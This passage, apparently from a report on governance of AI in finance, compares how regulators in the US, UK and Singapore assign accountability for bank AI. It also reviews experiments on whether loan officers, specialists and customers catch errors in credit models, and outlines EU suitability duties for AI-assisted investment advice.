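Morrison Foerster reports that the framework also lists operating volume as something that may affect how closely people are involved. High volume could support more oversight, because one fault reaches more customers, or less, because nobody can read that many files. An examiner could usefully ask which reason a bank has in mind.

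The OCC says the framework creates no supervisory expectations. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks needn't use it to assess themselves, and nothing in it is enforceable. But Schroeder (2026), in Reuters' *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, noted that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding. A bank that knows what its examiner will be reading has an obvious reason to prepare answers.

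The OCC used AI to help prepare the bulletin. According to a footnote, "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content, but the footnote doesn't name that person. James M. Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, so the reviewer and the official who answers for the result may be different people.

#### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher regulation of Wall Street, criticized the framework on 23 November. Phillip Basil, one of its directors, said the OCC had skipped the basic supervisory principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. He also called the framework inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

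Basil is right about the principle on boards, but the framework does not leave them out entirely. According to Morrison Foerster, its governance component says that boards and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives, assign responsibilities and receive information about important uses of AI. It does not say that the board has to answer for decisions. The agencies had removed the board from the model guidance seven months earlier, so the word "may" looks deliberate, though it might only reflect the OCC's decision not to create new duties in a guide for examiners.

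Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a distinct risk category, and banks needn't set a separate limit on how much AI risk they accept, yet boards "may" set one. These statements are slightly inconsistent, though not contradictory, and they leave a bank unsure whether its examiner would welcome such a limit.

Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, argued that a bank can't call its process credible if it can't explain why a model turned down a borrower. The group thinks the framework leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. US credit law partly addresses these concerns because it already requires specific reasons for a refusal, regardless of what the OCC tells its examiners, and the framework acknowledges that AI doesn't change banks' legal duties. The framework also warns that AI can make outcomes harder to explain.

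But the criticism is stronger when the two bulletins are read together. In April the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance problems. The November framework is mostly about other kinds of AI. Examiners therefore have less guidance specific to the ordinary kind of credit model used to refuse the nurse than they had in March. Better Markets wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. An audit could have caught the misread contracts, but an explanation would have helped only if the nurse understood that "short time in job" was false. NJTODAY.NEWS reported no response from the OCC.

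### A named manager in Britain

British regulators focus on the person responsible rather than on the AI model. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, they approve the people in a bank's most senior posts, and each of those people has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulators can fine that manager personally, but only if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

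This standard requires more than naming a responsible manager, but it doesn't make that manager automatically to blame for every mistake. One wrong refusal probably wouldn't breach it. But if the appeals team had reported in June that most successful appeals involved new contracts with the same employer, and the head of consumer credit had done nothing by October, that inaction would be much harder to defend as reasonable. Using a supplier doesn't remove the duty. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised an outsourced IT migration. The case didn't involve AI, but a bank that buys its credit model is in a similar position.

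The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regime has no prescribed senior manager responsibility for AI, so each firm decides who is accountable. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital to put a senior manager in charge of model risk, but that policy predates the wide use of generative AI. A language model that summarises loan files could belong to the head of credit, the head of technology or the head of operations. The bank has to choose before something goes wrong, because afterwards each will have good reasons to say that another was responsible.

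Davidson (2026) reported in January, in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, that lawyers had pressed the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to be clearer. Some in the industry object that managers shouldn't have to answer for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand those systems, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

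The objection has some merit if "understand" means being able to trace a score through a neural network, but little if it means knowing what data the system uses, how often it is wrong and for whom, and who can switch it off. A head of credit in 1990 answered for the lending of 200 loan officers without being able to see how each of them reasoned. But an AI system can make the same mistake in many decisions at once, which 200 officers rarely did.

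#### The Mills Review and the FCA's examples

In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review of AI's future in consumer finance, which reported in July. The review describes AI's autonomy on a scale of five roles and makes seven recommendations to the FCA. The law firm A&O Shearman says in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) that the Senior Managers Regime will stay as it is, and expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. So a bank may give an AI system a larger role without reducing its senior manager's role.

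The FCA also plans to review its "perimeter", the line between activities that need its authorisation and those that don't, within three to six months of the report. The perimeter affects accountability because a technology company that needs no authorisation has no approved senior manager for the FCA to question, even if its AI agent chooses loans for customers.

The FCA has ruled out new rules specifically for AI. It relies on the Senior Managers Regime, its expectations on governance, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work for good outcomes for ordinary customers, as FOW (2026) reported in June. Instead of new rules, it publishes examples of good practice and areas for improvement. *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, collects these from the FCA's supervision, its talks with firms and its AI testing programmes.

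Examples can show a manager what competent colleagues do, which helps clarify what "reasonable steps" means. They are weaker than rules because a bank can always argue that its own case is different. They may still carry weight, because a manager who ignored a published example of poor practice and then repeated it would find that hard to justify to the supervisor.

In Britain, the nurse could take her complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to compensate her. A fine on the senior manager would not go to her.

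### Singapore includes the agents

In its 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, holds a firm accountable for AI models from outside as well as for its own. It also asks each firm to keep its board and management aware of how the firm uses these models.

In November 2025 the authority proposed fuller guidelines on managing AI risk, which would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing it. Firms would list their uses of AI and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would match their controls, including human oversight, to the rating. The proposal covers generative AI and agents as well as older models, so a bank could use the same routine for a credit model and for the agent that acts on its score.

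That is simpler than the American arrangement, in which one bulletin covers the nurse's credit model and another covers the agent that writes her letter. Agents still raise their own questions, and a bank can consult the IMDA framework described earlier on some of them, though it comes from a different Singaporean regulator and isn't specific to banks.

### Is approval of each case a safeguard?

In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, questioned how much a human in the loop contributes to AI governance. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

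Doubts about the loan officer are well supported. Busy reviewers agree too easily, and they have less reason to read the file when the system is usually right. Requiring the officer's approval also spreads the blame. When the nurse complains, the officer can point to the model's recommendation, the model team to the officer's signature, and the head of consumer credit to the review. A senior manager who answers for all 10,000 applications has no one else to blame. If she decides that better data or a delay before each payout would prevent more errors than 30 extra reviewers, she can make that change, whereas an officer can only decide the file in front of him.

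Speed makes the doubt stronger. An agent that takes forty small actions to process one loan can't wait for forty signatures.

But accountability at the top comes late. A regulator may take years to fine a manager, and the nurse needs her car this month. Some harms can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudster who has already emptied the receiving account. A rule that somebody will answer for it afterwards makes the manager more careful in general, but does nothing else to stop the transfer.

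Individual review also reveals things that a manager's dashboard can't show. A rise in the refusal rate from 22% to 23% may look like ordinary monthly variation, but an officer who opens the nurse's file can see that the nurse has worked at the same hospital for nine years. Suppose a faulty model wrongly refuses 5% of 10,000 monthly applicants, and the manager's weekly report reveals the problem after seven days. By then, about 117 people have been wrongly refused. If officers with the power to approve had opened every refusal and caught 60% of the errors, about 47 people would have been wrongly refused. The officers' sudden disagreement with the model might also have alerted the manager on the second day instead of the seventh.

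All of this depends on the 60% figure. At 5%, the officers would have saved six people, and the bank could have spent the officers' wages better. The dispute is partly about a number that few banks have measured. It would be odd to settle it the same way for loan refusals, card payments and marketing letters.

Individual approval can stop an error before it reaches a customer, while accountability gives someone a reason to choose and pay for controls that work. A senior manager who drops individual approval should be able to show what will catch the errors instead, and one who keeps it should have test results showing that reviewers catch them. For refusals, where mistakes stay hidden and a good file often contains something the model missed, I expect individual review to be worthwhile more often than the officials' emphasis suggests.

 

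### Shops have to appoint their own

No regulator approves the person who runs pricing or theft alerts in a supermarket chain, and no one there has to file a statement of responsibilities. Instead, the company answers under consumer, data protection and competition law, and it pays any fines. British directors owe a duty of reasonable care, but they owe it to the company, so a customer whom the software overcharged can't rely on that duty. Inside the firm, accountability depends on job descriptions, employment contracts and supplier agreements. A British shop with FCA permission to offer credit is an exception, because the Senior Managers Regime applies to it.

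A theft alert in a shop shows what can go wrong when no one is named as responsible for the decision. Head office buys the software and sets its sensitivity. A guard supplied by an agency looks at the alert for a few seconds and stops an innocent shopper at the door. The store manager could have told him to let her go, but was in the stockroom. The guard is the only person the shopper has met, though he chose neither the software nor its sensitivity.

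The chain can divide the four jobs here as a bank does. The guard reviews the alert and may ignore it without giving a reason. The store manager may switch the system off for the day. The head of security at head office answers for every stop, including those by agency guards, and sees a monthly count of how many were mistaken. Compensation comes out of the security budget. The chain can write this down on one page without a regulator's involvement, but it has less reason to do so than a bank, because nobody will ask to see the page until a customer sues.

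## Experiments with loan decisions

A lender can run an experiment to measure how many of a credit model's mistakes its loan officers catch. It randomly assigns applications or staff to different review arrangements, waits to see which borrowers repay, and compares the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a difference arises because, for example, the best officers got the easiest files.

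Researchers have run experiments on loan decisions inside real lenders and, more cheaply, with loan professionals who judge old applications for a small bonus. The results seem to contradict each other. Software made more profitable loans than the underwriters at a US car lender, but staff at an Asian microloan company improved on the decisions of the software they worked with.

### Software against underwriters

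*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares how car loans turned out when software or a person made the lending decision. The loans came from one of the ten largest car lenders in the US, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealers. In 2013 the lender launched software that could make lending decisions without a person. It kept its underwriters and sent each application to the software or an underwriter with equal probability. It assigned about two million applications this way, and some 140,000 became loans.

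The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The software's borrowers also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points (6.8%), although they paid 0.44 points more interest. On a loan like the nurse's (€15,000 over four years at 7%), the extra interest would cost the customer about €150. The software was therefore better for the lender, but not necessarily for borrowers.

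The underwriters and the software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and harder to predict, the underwriters' results got worse, while the software's stayed fairly steady. This casts doubt on the common practice of sending difficult files to people.

Part of the reason may be how the lender paid its underwriters. Dealers take bids from several lenders, and this lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the deal had a reason to keep a risky borrower's loan just under that threshold. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters did approve riskier borrowers there, and at lower interest rates. After three years, the software's loans just under the threshold had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

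Indarte (2021), in a critique also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that the underwriters earned about $41 per contract on average, plus a quarterly payment tied to how their loans performed. Indarte also asks whether complicated loans are easier to manipulate. If they are, the underwriters' poor results on those loans stem partly from how they are paid, and a lender could improve those results by changing the bonus.

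Indarte had doubts about the lottery too. The comparison covers only loans that the lender made, and without data on refused applicants it can't show whether the software and the underwriters received similar people. It also can't show how many good borrowers either of them turned away. Nobody reviewed the software's decisions, so the experiment compares two ways of working without a checkpoint.

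### Two ways to be wrong about a borrower

A lender can approve someone who then defaults (a bad approval) or refuse someone who would have repaid (a wrongful refusal). An officer's overrides can reduce one type of error and increase the other, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the overrides affect each.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. The numbers are invented.

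| Who decides | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 790 | 40 | 110 | 60 |
| Model plus a selective officer | 810 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Model plus an officer who overrides at random | 800 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The selective officer overrides the model 40 times. She approves 30 applicants the model would have refused, and 26 of them repay. She also refuses ten it would have approved, four of whom would have defaulted. Her approvals add four defaults and her refusals prevent four, so defaults stay at 40, while wrongful refusals fall from 110 to 90. If she had only overridden the model's refusals, defaults would have risen to 44.

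Her colleague also approves 30 refused applicants and refuses ten approved ones, but picks them at random. Wrongful refusals still fall by about ten, because most of the refused applicants in this example would have repaid, but defaults rise by about ten. If one default costs as much as nine repaid loans earn, the selective officer makes the bank the profit of 20 repaid loans, while her colleague loses it the profit of about 80.

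A real bank can fill in only the first two columns, because it can't tell which applicants it was wrong to refuse. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people judge old applications that the lender approved. The researchers then know every outcome, but their sample excludes the applicants the lender turned away.

### Overriding the right cases

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment on what affects whether evaluators disagree with a model at the right moment. Each evaluator first decided alone on a loan application, then saw the model's recommendation and made a final decision. Across four conditions, the researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants and whether they saw the model's reasons.

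The final decisions were better than those made by people or the model alone, counting both correct approvals and correct refusals. Lu explained the result in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview. The model was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and the gain came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected a mistake. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse.

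Useful overrides tended to occur when the model's recommendation seemed to conflict with the reasons given for it. A hypothetical example is a recommendation to refuse a loan that lists nine years with the same employer and no late payments among its main factors. Evaluators who saw the model's reasons did not disagree with it much more often than the others, but they were better at choosing which recommendations to override. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in bad approvals, much as they do with the selective officer in the table.

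"Without a significant rise" could still mean a small rise that the experiment couldn't detect. Lu also gave only the direction of these effects in the interview, and a bank would need to know their size to work out whether the rescued loans pay for the evaluators' time.

Showing reasons helps less generally than the interview suggests. Lu's summary of his research, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that it helped evaluators who had rich information and hurt those who had little. A plausible explanation is that evaluators with little information cannot check the reasons, so even bad ones sound convincing.

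Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed with the model more when they made decisions differently from it, but this difference did not improve the results. A bank therefore can't get better overrides just by picking officers who make decisions differently from the model.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, reached a similar conclusion in a two-stage experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators received, whether the evaluators worked with the machine, and whether they saw its explanations. Evaluators did not improve on the machine when they had only a large amount of information or only the explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone.

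According to Lu and Zhang, the combination made evaluators think again. They connected newly noticed details with others they had overlooked, and some of those connections led them to correct the machine's mistakes. They also treated men and women more equally. The researchers found that predictions became more accurate too, which is stronger evidence of improvement than a lower default rate alone, because a lender can always lower its default rate by refusing more people.

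Both experiments are evidence against a common design in which a loan officer has four minutes per file and gets a score and a short list of reasons. The reasons were most useful to people who could compare them with a full file, which takes time to read.

Lu's summary describes two further field experiments in microlending that changed the instructions given to evaluators. The first set of instructions described the evaluators as the main authority and the AI as their assistant. The evaluators processed the information more deeply and felt more responsible, and their decisions did not get worse. The second set asked evaluators to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances, and their decisions became more accurate. Such instructions are easy to try, but their effect could easily wear off after staff have read them many times.

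### A slider for the credit score

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, ran an earlier experiment with lenders that all bought their credit scores from the same outside company. The lenders were suppliers that gave trade credit, letting business customers pay later. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider on the scoring platform that let them adjust a customer's score.

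Suppliers who had the slider set credit limits further from the model's recommendations. Late payments then fell more, and customers placed bigger orders, probably because suppliers have information about their customers that the model lacks.

*Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, casts doubt on that explanation. The extra adjustments were concentrated on newer customers, whom suppliers have had little time to learn about. They also appeared larger for public companies than for private ones, although outsiders usually know more about public companies. The slider may have worked partly by making lenders pay attention to a number they used to accept without thinking. Applying the result to banks is also risky because a supplier, unlike a bank, may gain a sale by raising a credit limit.

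More recent work suggests that reviewers can add something even without private knowledge. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) studied loans from 2007 to 2020 on LendingClub, the US platform whose data *CredWise* used. After the model set an interest rate, the platform randomly sent some borrowers to human verification. The researchers compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

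The verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the human adjustments helped predict who would default beyond what the model's rate predicted. Woo and colleagues conclude that the reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the model and found risk it had missed, although some of the increase may have been caution. The platform verified some borrowers because they needed a closer look, so the result depends on how well the researchers matched the borrowers. This makes it weaker evidence than if the researchers had assigned verification at random.

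### A yes or no instead of a score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested giving reviewers less information. They recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each specialist judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit, for 7,450 decisions in all. The researchers already knew which applicants had repaid on time, and paid the specialists ten cents for each correct decision.

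The specialists saw the size of the loan, the repayments, three outside credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in the job. A model trained on Home Credit's data estimated each applicant's chance of repaying. Every specialist worked under all five conditions, in random order:

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The exact score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
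| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Showing specialists the exact score was not significantly better than giving them no AI help. Telling them only whether the score was above 50 worked better than every other condition. It outperformed the exact score by 4 points, or 3 after adjusting for differences between the applications.

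#### Why less detail can help

The specialists gave their own judgement too much weight. For example, a specialist might read a file and estimate a 40% chance of repayment when the model's estimate is 55%. The model has already used everything in the file, so he should follow it and approve the loan. Instead, he averages the two estimates, gets 47.5% and refuses the loan.

Now he sees only that the score is above 50. If scores above 50 average 80%, he takes the midpoint of 40% and 80%, gets 60% and approves. The borderline score counts for more here because it is grouped with stronger scores.

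Simplifying the model's score can also make a decision worse. If the decision-maker's own estimate is 15% and the model's is 90%, seeing the exact score raises his estimate to 52.5%, and he approves the loan. The message "above 50" raises it only to 47.5%, so he refuses. A simplified signal helps only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils, which Dreyfuss and Hoong could find out only by testing it.

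The cut-off has to be roughly where someone relying on the model alone would switch from refusing to approving. In the experiment that was 50%, because each kind of error cost the specialist ten cents. The bank in the car-loan example refuses applicants with a default risk above 10%, so its message should say whether the chance of repayment is above 90%, since a 50% cut-off would tell its officers very little.

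#### A reviewer with nothing to add

With the yes-or-no signal, specialists took about 43 seconds per application, about three seconds less than with the exact score. They seem to have improved because they followed the model more often, not because the vaguer signal made them read the file more carefully, as one might have hoped after Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters.

The main limit of the experiment is that the specialists knew nothing useful that the model didn't. Always following the model would have been right 82% of the time, and approving everyone 66%. Even with the best signal, the specialists decided less accurately than the model alone would have, though the yes-or-no signal reduced their errors. A loan officer may know about a pending divorce or a new job, and pushing him towards the model's answer could lead him to disregard that knowledge.

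The effect also varied widely between people. Compared with no AI, the yes-or-no signal raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although both had started at about the same level. Less experienced specialists gained more than veterans. When the researchers let all the specialists choose, 69 asked for the exact score, 45 for a yes-or-no signal and 35 for no AI.

Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the best cut-off for each specialist would add another 2.5 points. A bank that did this would show two officers different messages about the same applicant, and would need to record which message each of them saw. Dreyfuss and Hoong registered a follow-up trial with 200 to 300 loan staff, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), but the entry lists no results.

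Simplifying the signals does not always help. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention a parallel study in which members of the public checked facts with AI and benefited no more from simplified signals than from the full score.

### Recommendations that discriminate

Firms also rely on reviewers to stop a model that treats some groups unfairly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. According to the European Commission, the study had 1,411 participants, all banking or human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. They made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from a fair or a discriminatory AI, and some later joined interviews and workshops.

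The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still influenced their decisions.

A year earlier, the EU Policy Lab (2024) had reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The two accounts are compatible, since someone could follow a third of the recommendations from each system, which would mean ignoring most of them while treating both systems alike. A bank needs to know how often its staff follow the advice before it chooses a remedy, because replacing a biased model with a fair one will change few decisions if staff usually ignore it.

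Blaming the result on carelessness alone would be unfair. Suppose a model approves 80% of men and 72% of women with the same finances. An officer who opens one refused woman's file sees an ordinary reason, such as a short time in her job. Nothing in the file shows that a man with the same record would have got the loan. A monthly comparison of similar applicants would show the gap, so this check is more a job for the bank's risk staff than for the loan officer.

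The experiment covered hiring as well as lending, and the participants were not making decisions about their own employers' customers. It still gives good reason to doubt that having a professional review a biased model's output is enough to protect applicants.

### Whether customers can spot the error

After a bank refuses credit, only the customer is likely to question the decision. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested how well customers can do this. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for a credit card and to accept or challenge five decisions made with an algorithm's help. Participants earned money for correct answers.

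The algorithm correctly accepted one application, correctly refused another, and wrongly refused the other three. In the first wrong refusal, it counted a debt-collection account that, according to the applicant's profile, didn't exist. In the second, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collections. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

The researchers gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random:

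| What the message explained | Spotted wrong data | Spotted reliance on one factor | Spotted ignored income | Right on all five, on average | Felt confident to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% | 72% |
| The factors it used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% | 78% |
| Factors, importance, averages and sources | 94% | 71% | 36% | 78% | 76% |
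| The same, plus the exact rule | 92% | 59% | 31% | 75% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were worse at judging its decisions, but they felt more confident and were more likely to say that they had enough information. A lender that tested its letters by asking customers whether the letters were clear would therefore have chosen the one that left customers worse at judging the algorithm's decisions.

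Belton and colleagues offer two explanations. More information may make the error harder to notice, or a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether it makes sense. For example, the rule in one message, reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), accepted applicants with fewer than 0.5 debt-collection accounts. The threshold is odd because accounts come in whole numbers, but a customer with none can easily confirm that they meet it.

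The overall scores are less impressive than they look. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so a participant who challenged every refusal without reading the explanation would have scored 80%. The best group scored 82% and the worst 75%. The groups' ranking by overall score could change with a different mix of right and wrong decisions.

What counted as an error is also debatable. Lenders use different criteria, and the researchers judged the decisions by their own simplified prediction of missed payments. A participant who thought it reasonable to refuse an applicant pursued by debt collectors, whatever his income, counted as wrong. Participants could check the mistake directly only in the wrong-data case.

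More than nine in ten people noticed when the algorithm's data contradicted the applicant's profile, whichever explanation they saw. If the bank's letter listed the employment dates it had used, the nurse would have a good chance of catching the mistake. She would be much less likely to notice that the model gave too much weight to time in a job, so the bank can't leave that check to its customers.

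### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Jansen and colleagues measured profit, including the extra interest borrowers paid, while Dreyfuss and Hoong counted correct decisions and weighted both kinds of error equally. Software could therefore earn more profit while making fewer correct decisions.

The model's accuracy matters because overriding a yes-or-no decision improves accuracy only if overrides are right more than half the time. Out of 100 Home Credit applications, the specialists alone got about 68 right and the model got 82, so the model was right in about 14 more of the cases where they disagreed. Staff in that position would do better never to override. The evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* also worked with a very accurate model, but they could find its mistakes because the reasons it gave sometimes conflicted.

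Reviewers also differ in what they know. The Home Credit specialists had no information that the model lacked. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied company records from small-business lending rather than running an experiment. They found that officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information. In *Second Opinions*, however, reviewers seem to have found extra risk in the same data the model had.

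Pay can lead underwriters to act against their own judgement. An underwriter who earns $41 per contract may see that a borrower is risky and still approve the loan. The Home Credit specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision, whether approval or refusal, so their mistakes were more likely to be honest. A bank that rewards officers for volume should expect results closer to the car lender's.

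The experiments seem to contradict each other most directly on how much the screen should show, but the two groups of staff needed different things. Lu and Zhang found that staff needed more information and explanations, whereas Dreyfuss and Hoong got better decisions by taking detail away. Lu and Zhang's microloan evaluators could correct some of the model's mistakes if they saw enough to find them. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists couldn't, so the screen that persuaded them to follow the model worked best.

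It is less clear whether staff should decide before they see the model's output. Wang and colleagues had every evaluator decide first, and the decisions improved, but the study had no comparison group that saw the recommendation first. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied the order and found no systematic effect, although the AI's signal came first in only a tenth of their cases.

A bank can test whether its loan officers' judgement is worth the cost by having them decide some files before they see the model's score, then checking who was right when they disagreed with it. The bank would have to lend to some of the disputed applicants to find out. If the officers' judgement is worth the cost, they should get the full file and the reasons for the score. Otherwise, the bank should give them a simpler signal or, where the law allows, stop sending them those cases.

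A third possibility is to hide the AI's output from the person who does the first assessment. In an experiment with purchasing staff at a Chinese environmental technology firm, described in Lu's research summary, buyers worked harder when only their managers saw the AI's recommendations. When buyers saw the recommendations themselves, they put in less effort and costs rose. A bank could show the score only to the senior credit manager, but loan officers might respond differently from buyers.

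### Applications written with AI

All the loan experiments so far tested scores or recommendations about applicants. Language models have since changed the applications too, because anyone can now use one to write a fluent, well-organised account of why they need a loan.

Lu and three colleagues tested the effect with 59 professional evaluators and 1,000 microloan applications, according to Lu's summary. They varied the share of applications written with AI help from none to 75%. When the share was 15–30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not change, apparently because good applicants explained themselves better. At 60–75%, the applications were so alike that the writing no longer helped evaluators tell applicants apart. Evaluators made less effort and approved fewer people, yet the loans they approved performed worse.

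A bank's own tests of its reviewers can therefore go out of date even if the bank changes nothing. An officer who in 2023 was good at inferring what a writer left unsaid may now be reading text written by a language model.

In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, Su et al. (2025) registered the next large test, a trial at a commercial bank with 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. The researchers planned to build an assistant by training general AI models on the bank's past loans. Half the officers were to work without it and a quarter with each of two versions, assigned partly by whether their staff number was odd or even. The trial records the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action, so the researchers can check which assessment was right when the two differed, at least for loans the bank makes. Officers were due to use the assistant until September 2026, and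 the trial's registered end date is September 2027.

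## Investment advice and private banking

A private banker usually advises on the client's own money and the client makes the final decision, whereas a loan officer decides what happens to the bank's money. The banker and the client can therefore each catch a wrong AI output before it does any damage, but this protects the client only if at least one of them checks it. An experiment at a German bank suggests that customers follow advice more readily when they know a banker was involved.

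### From the first meeting to the yearly review

Take an invented client, a woman of 58 who has sold her printing company and wants to place €6 million with a private bank. If the bank only advises her, the decisions look like this:

| Decision point | What AI can prepare | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the client | Summary of documents, list of news reports | Compliance officer |
| Risk profile | Score from a questionnaire | Adviser, after talking to the client |
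| Proposal | Draft portfolio | Adviser |
| Suitability check | Comparison of the proposal with the profile | Adviser, with control staff for exceptions |
| Consent | Written explanation of the proposal | Client |
| Execution | Order ready to send | System within price limits, trader outside them |
| Periodic review | List of portfolios that no longer fit | Adviser |

Before a private bank accepts a client who has sold her company, it has to learn how she became wealthy and where the money she is bringing came from. Software can read the sale contract, compare the price with the company's accounts and search the news for her name and the buyer's. An empty search result may mean a clean record or a misspelt name, so the compliance officer needs to see what the software searched for. If the client were a government minister, EU anti-money-laundering rules would also require senior management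 to approve her.

Every later step relies on the risk profile. The client says in the questionnaire that she can wait ten years and wouldn't sell in a crisis, so the software gives her a "growth" profile and proposes putting 70% of her money, or €4.2 million, into shares. If shares fell by 40%, she would lose €1.68 million, or 28% of her money, which her profile allows.

But she will owe €1.2 million in tax on the sale, and over lunch she told her banker that she wants to buy her daughter a €2 million farm next year. That leaves €2.8 million to live on, and the same fall in shares would cost her 60% of it. An automated suitability check would miss this because it compares the proposal with the profile, and both come from the same questionnaire. A better questionnaire would have revealed the tax bill, but only the banker knew about the farm because she had mentioned it in conversation.

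### How the contract moves the checkpoint

In an advisory mandate, the bank recommends and the client decides. In a discretionary mandate, she lets the bank trade for her within agreed limits. In an execution-only service, she chooses her own investments and the bank just carries out her orders. The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, attaches different duties to each. This table follows its Article 25, which ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, reproduces in its online rulebook:

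| Service | Who decides on a trade | What the bank must assess | What a non-professional client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory mandate | Client | Whether the investment suits her | A suitability statement, normally before the trade |
| Discretionary mandate | Bank | Whether the investment suits her | Periodic reports with an updated statement |
| No advice, complex product | Client | Whether she has the knowledge and experience for it | A warning if she doesn't, or if she won't say |
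| No advice, simple product, at her own initiative | Client | Neither of these | Notice that the bank hasn't checked |

Under a discretionary mandate, the client doesn't approve individual trades. Suppose the bank runs 3,000 such portfolios and its software proposes selling one bond from 1,900 of them overnight. Nobody will read 1,900 proposals, so a portfolio manager approves the idea once and the software applies it wherever the client's limits allow. Those limits are then the checkpoint that matters. The mandate has to list the types of investment the bank may buy and sell and any it may not, and software can enforce that list exactly. But someone has to turn an instruction like "nothing too risky before my daughter's farm" into a numerical risk limit and a date before software can enforce it.

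A bank that is not advising a client may start to do so through its software. The simple-product exception applies only if the client acts on her own initiative. Under MiFID II's preamble, she does not if she is responding to a personalised message meant to influence a specific trade. If the bank's app shows her the message "clients like you are buying this fund", the bank could therefore lose the exception, and the message may itself amount to a personal recommendation, which has to suit her. The person who approves the app's message templates is in effect deciding which service the bank provides.

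### The duty to recommend only what suits the client

The detailed EU rules, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, apply three tests to each transaction. It must fit the client's aims and tolerance for risk, she must be able to bear the possible losses, and she must have enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If she counts as a professional client, the bank may assume that she passes the third test. Being rich doesn't make her a professional, and experience running a business doesn't teach her how complex investments such as structured bonds work.

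The rules forbid a bank from making a recommendation if it lacks the necessary information or if nothing it offers is suitable. If an adviser asks a language model for a portfolio, the model will normally write one, so the system around it needs a way to return no proposal.

A recommendation to switch investments also requires calculating how long the savings will take to cover the cost of switching. Suppose the software recommends moving €1 million from a fund that charges 1.4% a year to one that charges 0.9%, at a one-off cost of €12,000. The switch saves €5,000 a year, so it takes 2.4 years to recover the cost. It is a poor idea if the client needs the money in a year to buy a farm.

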